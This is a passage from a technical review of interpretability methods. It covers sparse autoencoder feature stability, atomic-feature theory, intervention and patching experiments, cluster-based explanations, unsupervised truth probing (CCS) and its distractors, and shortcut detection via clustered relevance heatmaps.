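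One run might place its directions at midnight, 8:00 and 16:00 on the 24-hour circle, and another at 4:00, noon and 20:00. The first SAE represents 2:00 as 1.155 of "midnight" plus 0.577 of "8:00", and the second as 1.155 of "4:00" plus 0.577 of "20:00". Both reconstructions are exact and have the same sparsity penalty. Since each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, no cosine exceeds 0.5 and no feature has a match. A researcher with only one of these dictionaries might report that the network has a concept of midnight, even though only the circle is common to both runs.

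If the sentences mentioned only midnight, 8:00 and 16:00, sparsity would resolve the ambiguity in favour of the first dictionary, which would need one feature per sentence while the second would need two.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features could point in any direction, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. The 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared about 25% of the time. The runs did recover similar planes. This fits the uniqueness theorems, whose spark condition rules out features that share a plane.

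The evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. Unstable features from one run spanned a space that also fitted the unstable features of other runs well. This space was much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, or 59 to 65% of the available 768. The figure for equal numbers of stable features was about 80%. Many small planes could add up to a space of that size, but so could other arrangements. The researchers say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

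Unstable features seem to contribute to reconstruction. The team built an SAE from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief training, it reconstructed GPT-2's representations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but some of its features had become less repeatable. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, found low agreement between runs, with an average matched cosine of about 0.35. It likewise interprets this as a sign that the runs describe the same representations in different but equally valid ways.

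### Splitting and absorption

Dictionary size also affects which features appear. In *feature splitting*, several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace a broad feature from a smaller one. In *absorption*, the broad feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from earlier work in which a feature for words that start with L doesn't activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. The "dog" feature that doesn't activate on labradors is another example.

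*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) explains both effects by how many directions an SAE has available for a family of features. Suppose a network represents a dog as "pet" plus "dog" and a cat as "pet" plus "cat".

- With one direction, the SAE learns mostly "pet", which is active on both animals.
- With two directions, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". Each animal needs only one active feature, but no feature is active on all pets.
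- With three directions, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, but each animal now needs two active features.

The broad feature can therefore disappear as the dictionary grows and return when it grows further, provided the SAE is allowed to use enough features at once. This is compatible with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary can't contain a feature that is active only when another is, because his proof applies to SAEs with a sparsity penalty, which always penalizes a second active feature. Peng and colleagues study SAEs that set a fixed limit on the number of active features and don't penalize features within that limit.

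Absorption probably isn't the main cause of differences between seeds. According to Paulo and Belrose, it becomes more common with longer training and with fewer active features, but both changes made their SAEs more similar across seeds.

Features can also disappear within a single dictionary when the wording changes. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added adjectives to nouns to make phrases such as "yellow shovel". Some of the noun's features switched off, rather than all staying active alongside the adjective's.

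### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that these differences are compatible with a single true list of features. They postulate that the sparse sums of dictionary learning describe a language model exactly, so that its representation of a text $x$ is

$$f(x)=Az(x),$$

where $A$ contains the directions, which they call atomic, and $z(x)$ has at most $s$ coefficients above zero and none below. As in Nelson and colleagues' theorem, a large code must not produce a tiny vector, but here this has to hold for every combination of up to $2s$ directions.

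In their first theorem, they prove that this list is unique in a fairly strong sense. Suppose the texts contain every combination of $s$ features, with enough variation in strength. Then any other dictionary that describes all the representations exactly with $s$ or fewer active features must have more directions than $A$ and still need $s$ of them. A dictionary with fewer directions than $A$ would need at least $2s$ active features for some texts. Earlier uniqueness theorems compared only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity.

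They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the two together. The new word saves space until the person needs to describe a tree on its own. Without a word for "tree", the person has to say "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", two words instead of one.

No real SAE has room for every feature or reconstructs perfectly, so their second theorem, the *recovery principle*, covers dictionaries that are too small. Number the atomic features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active. A well-trained dictionary with $m$ directions will approximately recover feature $i$ if

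$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. The sum measures how much activity the dictionary has to leave out even if it keeps the $m$ most common features. As $m$ grows, the sum shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features. The theorem assumes that the SAE has the correct allowance $s$ and that no feature always comes with another. A third theorem allows for families like "pet" and "dog". It guarantees features that are active on the right texts, though their directions may differ from the original ones.

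If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the guarantee covers fewer than 64 features in a dictionary of 4,096. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and found much better recovery in simulations. The theory therefore predicts that the set of recurring features will grow, but not how large it should be.

### Tests on embedding models

The researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, usually so that a search system can find texts with similar meanings. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features.

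If the theory is right, many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger sizes. Common features were more likely to persist. The larger SAEs had about as many broad features as the smaller SAEs, plus many additional rare features, whereas k-means clusters became smaller as K increased.

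Some features that didn't persist combined several concepts. One feature in a smaller SAE was active on mathematical transforms and on the question of whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons. The largest SAE had separate features for the word "transform", the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of text and found that between 26% and 59% of the directions matched for each pair of collections. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, with a median of 1%. However, eight of the ten pairs of collections shared at least one dataset, so some of the agreement may come from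 shared texts.

Their last prediction is that a large enough SAE recovers broad and narrow features together. They checked this with word beginnings, places and biological species, and recovery was best in the two largest sizes at every level. This table shows how often the Gemini feature for words starting with "a" was active on words with four different beginnings:

| SAE size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
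|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The SAE with 2,048 features had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and its "a" feature was mostly inactive on those words. The SAE with 131,072 features had the general "a" feature and all four specific ones. When the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared. Feature splitting may therefore result mainly from allowing too few active features.

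Embedding models are a fairly special case because their training rewards vectors that capture what a whole text is about, whereas GPT-2 is trained to predict one token at a time. Many of GPT-2's unstable features responded to fragments of words, which usually matter little to a text's topic. Embeddings may therefore contain fewer of the features that SAEs are least likely to recover in repeated runs, although the "a" feature shows that they encode some spelling. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on representations inside language models.

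### How far the results conflict

The 70% and 30% figures are compatible because Peng and colleagues measured how much of a small dictionary persists as it grows, while Paulo and Belrose measured how much of a large dictionary recurs with a new seed. About 3,000 directions persisted from Gemini's SAE with 4,096 features. They make up only 2.3% of an SAE with 131,072 features, so all of them could recur with every seed even if most of the larger dictionary did not. Both groups found that common features are more likely to recur.

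Paulo and Belrose think that SAEs diverge as they grow, because the percentage of features shared between runs falls. But the recovery principle implies that the number of shared features should rise, which can happen even when the percentage falls.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that on layer 7 of GPT-2, 44.7% of features were stable with 16,384 features, 44.0% with twice as many and 43.2% with four times as many. The number of stable features therefore rose from about 7,300 to 14,400 and then 28,300. On the same layer of Pythia-160M, the largest SAE did much worse, with 31.6% of its features stable and 46.8% unstable, but the number of stable features still rose slightly.

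These counts favour the atomic theory over the view that larger dictionaries simply diverge. The theory also requires that the stable features of the small SAEs still be present in the large ones, which the counts don't show. To test that, a researcher could train SAEs with several seeds at each size on the same layer of a language model and track individual features across seeds and sizes.

Even a stable set that kept growing wouldn't prove the postulate. The time-of-day circle has no atomic directions, but if people mentioned some times, such as midnight and noon, much more often than others, every run might place its features at those times.

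### Repeatable features and the data

A feature can recur simply because the data contain a strong pattern. Peng and colleagues compared their largest SAEs for Gemini and Nemotron and found about 11,000 matching features, or 8% of each dictionary. Examples include trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and species of milkvetch. They suggest that sparse representations may push different models, and perhaps people, towards the same concepts. A simpler explanation is that the models were trained on many of the same kinds of text, and that texts about tariffs share a distinctive vocabulary. Running the same analysis on plain word counts would show how many of these features can be found without a neural network.

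The random GPT-2 shows that not every network gives equally stable features from the same text. But a trained network can encode patterns in its input that it doesn't need for its task, such as which camera took a photograph. A feature for such a pattern could recur with every seed, at every dictionary size and even in a second network, without affecting any of the answers.

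## Interventions: whether the model uses what a cluster marks

Tidy, repeatable clusters can mark something the network never uses. Suppose the network in our example of dogs and cats represents each photograph by two numbers. The first is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The second is +3 for photographs from a phone and −3 for those from a compact camera. The output layer uses only the first number. If all four combinations are equally common, the best split into two clusters is by camera, because the camera accounts for 90% of the variance. But changing the second number from +3 to −3 never changes the network's answer.

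To find this out, someone has to change the representation and watch the output, which is what researchers mean by an intervention.

### A criterion with two parts

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) proposes that a part of a model represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. It must be active when the input is an instance of the concept (*coactivation*), and removing or manipulating it must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions (*functional role*). For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and removing it makes the network fail at sums it could do before. The camera number in our example meets the first condition for "taken with a phone" but not the second.

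Freiesleben uses the criterion to question some well-known results about image networks. Network dissection compares the area of an image where a unit is active with the area that people have marked as an object, such as an airplane. The unit counts as a match if the overlap is more than 4% of the two areas combined. In one network, 37 units matched "airplane". When researchers later removed units, accuracy on individual classes fell by only about 8% on average, although it fell by 50% in one case.

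Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 aeroplane units would also do little harm, but this is a guess. The units might be backups for one another, in which case removing all of them would do a lot of harm even though removing a few would do little. A deletion that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the deleted units, unless the experimenter has also removed any backups.

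Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with an extra loss term that discouraged units from responding selectively to particular classes. Accuracy sometimes improved, so a network doesn't need units that respond selectively to dogs to recognise dogs.

Even a successful intervention does not establish what the part stands for. In another of Freiesleben's examples, researchers find a direction for "basketball" by comparing photographs with and without basketballs, but basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection. Adding the direction may well change the network's predictions even if it is a direction for "orange". Photographs of a blue basketball and an orange fruit would help more to distinguish the two concepts than thousands more photographs of the usual kind. Räz describes a related problem with choosing the best match from a fixed list of concepts, since the right concept may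 not be on the list. Anyone who clusters representations without regard to the task and names the clusters afterwards faces both problems.

### Deleting, replacing and adding

Let $h$ be a representation, $c$ a centroid or feature direction, and $\hat c$ the same direction scaled to length 1. Most interventions take one of these forms:

- *Deleting* removes whatever $h$ contains along the direction: $h'=h-(h\cdot\hat c)\,\hat c$.
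- *Replacing*, or patching, puts another vector in the place of $h$, such as a centroid: $h'=c$.
- *Adding*, or steering, pushes $h$ along the direction by a chosen amount: $h'=h+\alpha\,\hat c$.

Each intervention needs a control, because damaging a network in almost any way can change its output. The usual control for deleting or adding a direction is to do the same with a random direction, keeping the size of the change equal when adding. This is a weak control. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given direction, so a random push moves the representation only about 4% as far along the direction the output depends on as a push of the same size in that direction would. A second direction from the same clustering or dictionary is a much better control, because it also lies where real representations vary. For patching, the obvious controls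 are another cluster's centroid and the vector of a real token of the same kind.

Ronge and colleagues applied Freiesleben's criterion to their SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B. When they strengthened the coffee feature in layer 18, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they suppressed it, the model continued a sentence about a product from Brazil for a Swedish breakfast with "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee". Both parts of the criterion seem to hold for this feature.

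Steering also confirmed that the "exposure" feature has the wrong label, since suppressing it removed talk of exposure from text about photography too.

The right steering strength depends on the feature. The examples that worked used multipliers from 2 to 15. Steering tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and had little effect in late ones. Earlier work by Anthropic, an AI company, had found that multipliers between −5 and 5 barely affected a model's score on a broad knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues point out that this could also happen if the features had little influence on anything. A researcher who tries many layers and strengths and reports the best result should give the control direction the same number of attempts. A successful intervention also doesn't prove that a dictionary contains the network's own features, since dictionaries kept close to random directions did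 about as well as trained ones at editing facts.

### Patching with a centroid

The September 2026 experiment that gave a language model real and decoy sets of passages also tested whether its clusters affect behaviour. The experimenter gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a prompt and let it continue normally. He then ran the prompt again, replacing the vector of the last token after layer 20 with

$$h'=\mu+\|h-\mu\|\,\hat c,$$

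where $\mu$ is the mean of all the activations and $\hat c$ is the direction from that mean to the cluster's centroid. The new vector is as far from the mean as the old one was.

One prompt ended with "import java", as in a computer program. Normally the model continued with ".io.InputStream". When the experimenter patched in the centroid of a cluster that mostly holds the token "org" in similar lines of code, the model instead continued with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", which could follow "org". Another prompt ended with "was". When the experimenter patched in the centroid of a cluster of sentence-final full stops, the model produced a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

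These results show that a centroid can carry enough information to redirect the model's output, and that the later layers use that information. Random damage would be unlikely to produce such specific continuations. But two successes don't show how often the method works. A method that works only 22% of the time would still succeed on two randomly chosen clusters about 5% of the time, and people rarely choose examples for a write-up at random.

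The examples also provide little evidence about the clustering. Patching replaced the whole vector, so it removed everything specific to "java". The average of 20 "org" tokens chosen by spelling alone, or the vector of a single "org" token, might have worked as well. A more informative experiment would patch a few hundred randomly chosen clusters into random prompts, and have a judge match each continuation to its cluster without knowing which one the experimenter had used. It would also compare neighbouring clusters, such as the model's three clusters for "in", which should produce different continuations if the differences between them matter.

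### Vectors the model never produces

A centroid is an average, so it may not resemble the vector any real input produces. Suppose the vectors in the "org" cluster, measured from the overall mean, share a component of length 3. Each also has a perpendicular component of length 4 that reflects its context and points in a different direction for each token. Every vector then has length 5. Averaging nearly cancels the context components, so the centroid has length of about 3. Rescaling it to length 5 makes the shared component about 1.67 times as large as in any real token's vector and leaves almost no context component. The model may respond differently to this vector than to a real "org".

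The problem is worse for a circular arrangement like the times of day, because the average of all the times is the centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any time.

Patching can also work through a pathway that is normally inactive, as Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023. Suppose our dog and cat network has a third number, which is 0 for every ordinary photograph but would make the network answer "dog" if it rose. Leaving out the species, a phone photograph has the values (3, 0) for camera and third number, and a compact-camera photograph has (−3, 0). An experimenter now patches along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, giving the compact-camera photograph the phone photograph's value on that direction. The result is

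$$(-3,0)+\frac{6}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,3).$$

A cat photographed with the compact camera now gets the answer "dog". The network never uses the camera, but the experimenter might conclude that it does, because the diagonal also separates phone from compact-camera photographs perfectly and so seems to meet both parts of Freiesleben's criterion. Patching the camera number alone has no effect. Patching the third number alone also has no effect, because that number is 0 in both photographs.

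Patching a direction can change the output by opening a pathway that no ordinary input would. To guard against this, researchers can split the direction into its parts and patch each one separately. Directions optimised for their effect on the output are the most exposed to this problem. The difference between two centroids is safer because it has no component along any activation that is the same for every input. However, patching it can still produce unusual combinations of activations that open such a pathway.

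### Explaining single predictions with clusters

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) links clusters to individual predictions. Its method, LACOAT, uses Ward's rule to cluster the representations of words in the training text, much as Dalvi and colleagues did for BERT. For a new sentence, it estimates how much each token contributed to the prediction and keeps the top tokens that together make up half of the total contribution. A classifier assigns each of these tokens to a cluster, and ChatGPT describes what the sentence has in common with the cluster's members.

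For tasks such as judging a film review, the models predict from the vector of a special token that represents the whole text. In the last layer, this token usually contributed most, so the explanation consists of similar reviews from the training data. In one case, BERT misclassified a negative review as positive. The cluster contained both praise and complaints and was described as having no clear relation, which could have warned a user about the error.

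The assignment step also makes many mistakes. In the sentiment task, it assigned only 68% of held-out representations from BERT's last layer to the right cluster, although the right cluster was among its top five predictions 94% of the time.

To test whether the clusters matter, Yu and colleagues subtracted the mean vector of the most important cluster from the special token's last-layer vector and recorded how often the prediction changed. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length. These are the results for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT:

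| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy without cluster vector | Predictions changed | Changed by random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The contrast with the random vectors has a less interesting possible explanation. If $h$ belongs to the cluster, it is close to the cluster's mean $c$, so subtracting $c$ removes almost all of $h$ rather than just one direction. With so little information left, the classifier would give nearly every review the same default answer, which would change about half of the predictions in a task with two equally common answers. Subtracting a random vector leaves most of $h$ intact, so it can't rule this out. Subtracting the mean of a different cluster with the same predicted label would be a fairer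 comparison. If that changed just as many predictions, the particular cluster would explain nothing beyond the label.

The low figure for the third task fits this account less well. Yu and colleagues suggest that the relevant information for that task is spread over several clusters.

An effect is also easy to find in the last layer. After RoBERTa was trained on film reviews, 95% of its last-layer clusters each consisted almost entirely of tokens from reviews with the same label, so assigning a review to a positive cluster comes close to restating the model's prediction.

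### A stricter test of deletion

In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) used proper deletion, in an earlier layer for RoBERTa and BERT. They compared clustering with a new method that learns a list of vectors and assigns each token to one of them, rather like k-means with extra training. For each text, they found the most important token and removed the direction of its assigned centroid or learned vector from the representation of the whole text.

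On film reviews, deleting the centroid's direction lowered accuracy by 28.6% for RoBERTa, 22.8% for Qwen2.5-3B, 14.1% for Llama-2-7B and 6.0% for BERT. Across 12 combinations of model and task, clustering caused the largest drop in three and the new method in five. As a further control for the new method, the researchers deleted another vector from its learned list that was in use for other tokens. Deleting the chosen vector did more damage in eight of nine comparisons, which is better evidence of specificity than a comparison with a random direction.

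But these are the accuracies of a probe that the researchers trained on the unaltered representations, so they don't show that the model's own answers would change.

In the most dramatic result, the new method reduced accuracy on film reviews for RoBERTa from about 88% to 6%. But the deletion reversed the information rather than removing it. With two possible answers, a probe that had lost all the information would be right about half the time, while one that is right 6% of the time would be right 94% of the time if we reversed its answers.

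This can happen, for example, if every text has a large shared component of 10 and a second number that gives the sentiment. A positive review is (10, 1), and its most important word, perhaps "superb", is (10, 3). Deleting the word's direction from the review leaves about (0.55, −1.83), so the positive review now looks negative. In the same way, negative reviews come to look positive. Subtracting the shared mean from both vectors first would avoid this, since the review and the word would then be (0, 1) and (0, 3), and deletion would leave zero.

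The clustering method looked more useful in one test with people than in another. In Yu and colleagues' study, annotators who saw the sentence and the prediction found that the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 of 50 cases. In Garg and colleagues' study, 14 people saw only a word cloud and guessed whether the model had classified the review as positive or negative. They were right 54% of the time with clusters and 78% with the study's new method. The studies used different layers, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, it is much easier to find an explanation helpful when you can already see the prediction than to work out the prediction from the explanation.

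### Searching for what a model takes to be true

The clearest case of researchers mistaking a prominent grouping for a concept involves truth. A language model may produce false text, for instance by imitating a common misconception, even though its representations contain the right answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to recover such answers without labels, using a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

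CCS starts with yes-no questions and makes two versions of each, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call these $x^+$ and $x^-$. The representations of the two versions differ in an obvious way, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so CCS subtracts the mean of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector and does the same for "No". It then trains a linear probe that turns each vector into a probability $p$ that the statement is true, by minimising

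$$\left[p(x^+)-\left(1-p(x^-)\right)\right]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy both.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options were equally common, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group is "yes", so the researchers counted whichever assignment scored better.

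They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models were not misled, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS applied to the same model stayed accurate, at 83.8%. They had hoped for this kind of result, but it complicates Freiesleben's criterion. If the answers get worse while the direction stays accurate, the direction can't be all that determines the answers. A test of whether the model uses the direction would have to measure something else, such as whether changing the direction alters what the model writes when it has no reason to imitate mistakes.

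### Why any distinction satisfies the criterion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS criterion has nothing specifically to do with truth. Take any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let $g$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and set

$$p(x^+)=g,\qquad p(x^-)=1-g.$$

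The first term is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the second is zero because one of them is always 0. This probe therefore achieves the best possible score, although for every question it only reports whether the number of letters is even.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Suppose a probe gives the two versions of a question probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Replacing these with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer, but the probabilities still miss a total of 1 by 0.1, and the most confident one is still 0.1 from certainty. By reversing the right questions, one can turn any probe into one for any other property without changing the loss. (The theorem uses a corrected loss that treats confidence near 0 and near 1 alike, which the original didn't.)

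The theorems don't establish which probe training will find. CCS uses a linear probe, and most representations probably have no direction that encodes whether a question has an even number of letters. So the proof refutes the argument that consistency singles out truth, but only experiments can show whether CCS finds something else in practice.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In one such experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" in place of "yes" and "no". They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. They applied CCS to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, from 50 random starting points. They also ran two other methods on the differences between the two versions of each prompt. One was k-means with K = 2, and the other, based on principal component analysis (PCA), splits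 the differences along their direction of greatest variance.

All three methods separated positive from negative reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced accuracy on the reviews to about 50%, the same as guessing. K-means and PCA sorted the prompts by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. Many of the CCS probes did too, some with 100% accuracy, while others found neither distinction.

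It may seem odd that CCS could find the extra word at all, since both versions of a prompt end with the same one. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain this by supposing that the model also represents combinations of features. Suppose one number in the representation has these values:

| Last word | "Positive" version | "Negative" version | Difference |
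|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The number changes sign between the two versions of every prompt, as it would if it represented truth, but the change reflects only which word came last. Subtracting the overall means doesn't help, because both means are already zero.

In a more natural experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, they did so only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

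The researchers caution that a direction that predicts Alice's opinion might track her beliefs, or it might only track whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. The two explanations fit the data equally well.

Truth is sometimes the more prominent feature. When Chinchilla had to choose between two topics for a text, the correct choice stood out more than the extra word, and k-means and PCA mostly found it. For the smaller T5-11B, every unsupervised method was near chance on that task. A probe trained with labels could solve it, so the representation contained the answer, but other differences were larger, as in the example of the camera and the dogs.

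CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. Farquhar and colleagues cite Emmons, who found that PCA was about 97% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. Most of CCS's success apparently came from pairing the prompts and looking for the largest remaining difference, and enforcing the laws of probability added little.

### Repairs and what they leave open

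Laurito and colleagues use clustering to remove many such distractions. They first average the vectors for the two versions of each prompt. A number for truth has opposite signs in the two versions, so it cancels, while a number for "Banana" or "Shed" stays. Clustering the averages then groups the prompts by their extra word, regardless of truth. Within each cluster, they subtract the mean of the "positive" versions from each "positive" version, and do the same for the "negative" versions. In the table above, every "positive" version in the Banana cluster has the value +1, so subtracting the mean leaves zero and removes the distraction. The number for truth remains because each cluster contains both good and bad reviews.

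When the prompts contained extra words, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77 and the accuracy of the PCA method from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe trained with labels scored 0.94.

Laurito and colleagues also failed to reproduce one of the original results. Farquhar and colleagues described an anti-capitalist Alice who always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. Almost half of their CCS probes matched her answers on those texts. Laurito and colleagues tested three other models and found high accuracy both with and without their correction. The probes' failure may therefore depend on the model, and even in the original study, k-means and PCA mostly identified the correct topic.

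The method still depends on how researchers build the questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases. Farquhar and colleagues found that adding an instruction to interpret each question literally changed accuracy on a set of questions about common misconceptions. That instruction shouldn't affect a method that detects what a model represents as true.

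It is harder to distinguish a model's own knowledge from the beliefs of a character it is simulating. The character's beliefs can be as consistent as anyone's, so adding more laws of logic to the criterion won't exclude them. Burns has suggested that a model may have only a few truth-like features, in which case researchers could list them all and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because tracking the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. Laurito and colleagues say their correction doesn't solve this problem either.

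Interventions could help narrow such a list. If a direction represents only Alice's opinion, changing it should alter what the model writes on her behalf, but not its answer to a plain question when the prompt doesn't mention her. Changing a direction that represents what the model itself treats as true should affect that plain answer, as well as tasks that depend on the fact without stating it. For example, an intervention that changes which city the model places further north should also affect its choice of route.

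## What clusters and features have revealed in practice

Unsupervised groupings have sometimes led researchers to a fact they didn't know and could then confirm in another way, such as by editing a photograph or checking medical records. These cases are better evidence than a high score, but their strength depends heavily on what the researchers clustered and how they chose which cluster to report.

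### Clustering explanations

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.) One was a neural network first trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image and passes the summary to a linear model. Both classifiers were about equally good at finding horses.

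The researchers explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's score for "horse" among the pixels of the photograph. The method works backwards from the output. If a unit has a relevance of 6, and two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, those inputs receive 4 and 2. The pixels' shares form a heatmap of the parts of the photograph that counted towards "horse".

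The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier's evidence for a horse became much weaker, while the network was hardly affected. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

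The researchers had first noticed the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, without any clustering. They then tested whether clustering could find such shortcuts across a whole collection. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, shrinks the heatmaps for a class to a common size and links each one to its most similar neighbours. If $W$ contains the strengths of the links and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the total strength of each heatmap's links, the matrix

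$$L=D-W$$

has one zero eigenvalue for every completely separate group. Four heatmaps joined in two pairs by links of strength 1 give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between the pairs changes these to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the jump from 0.1 to 2 still suggests two groups.

The Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps formed four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the copyright tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. In the preprint, the researchers also clustered the photographs themselves and found only one dense group, so this clustering did not reveal the tag.

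The method also revealed that the neural network had learned to use padding to recognise aeroplanes. To make photographs square, the researchers had padded them by repeating the border pixels, which usually produced plain blue strips in photographs of aeroplanes. They had missed the network's use of these strips when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

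These clusters grouped explanations, which leave out whatever had no effect on the answer. In the invented dog and cat network, k-means split the representations by camera because the camera number was large, although the output layer ignored it. Multiplying each number by its output weight before clustering would turn the camera number into 0 for every photograph, and the clusters would then follow species. Clustered heatmaps therefore come much closer than clustered activations to showing what a model uses, if the heatmaps are accurate.

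The heatmaps also helped explain why both classifiers did better on horse photographs with hurdles. They indicate that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles, while the network focused on the jumping horse and its rider. Accuracy alone might have suggested that both relied on the hurdles.

A heatmap shows where in an image the evidence was, so this approach works best for shortcuts with a fixed position. A slight colour cast over the whole picture would probably be harder to find. A person also has to recognise when the highlighted evidence is irrelevant, as with a copyright tag in a picture of a horse. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a later review, describes a follow-up method, Class Artifact Compensation, intended to correct reliance on such shortcuts after training.

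### Groups on which a classifier fails

Clustering activations can also help find errors. A classifier that is usually right may still do badly on a small group that nobody has labelled. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tried to find such groups by clustering the vectors in the classifier's last hidden layer separately for each class.

The classifier's answer depends only on the input's representation vector, so if two groups in the same class had the same distribution of vectors, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A large accuracy gap therefore implies that their vectors differ, but the groups could still be two ends of one continuous cloud rather than separate clusters.

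Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means often missed small groups even when they were well separated. This is a serious problem because classifiers often fail on rare groups. Their procedure, George, chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette coefficient, then clusters again with a larger number to look for small clusters the first pass missed, and discards those that appear spurious.

They tested George on four datasets in which they already knew some of the groups on which the model performed poorly. The table shows how well the best-matching cluster captured each group, and the share of training runs in which George produced a cluster at least that good.

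| Group | Share of its class | Share of the cluster | Share of the group captured | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds photographed on land | 5% | 19% | 91% | 100% |
| Land birds photographed on water | 5% | 33% | 93% | 100% |
| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% | 100% |
| Handwritten 8s, made rare on purpose | 1.2% | 54% | 74% | 80% |
| Benign skin lesions without a coloured patch | 48% | 99% | 59% | 100% |
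| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 77% | 92% | 70% |

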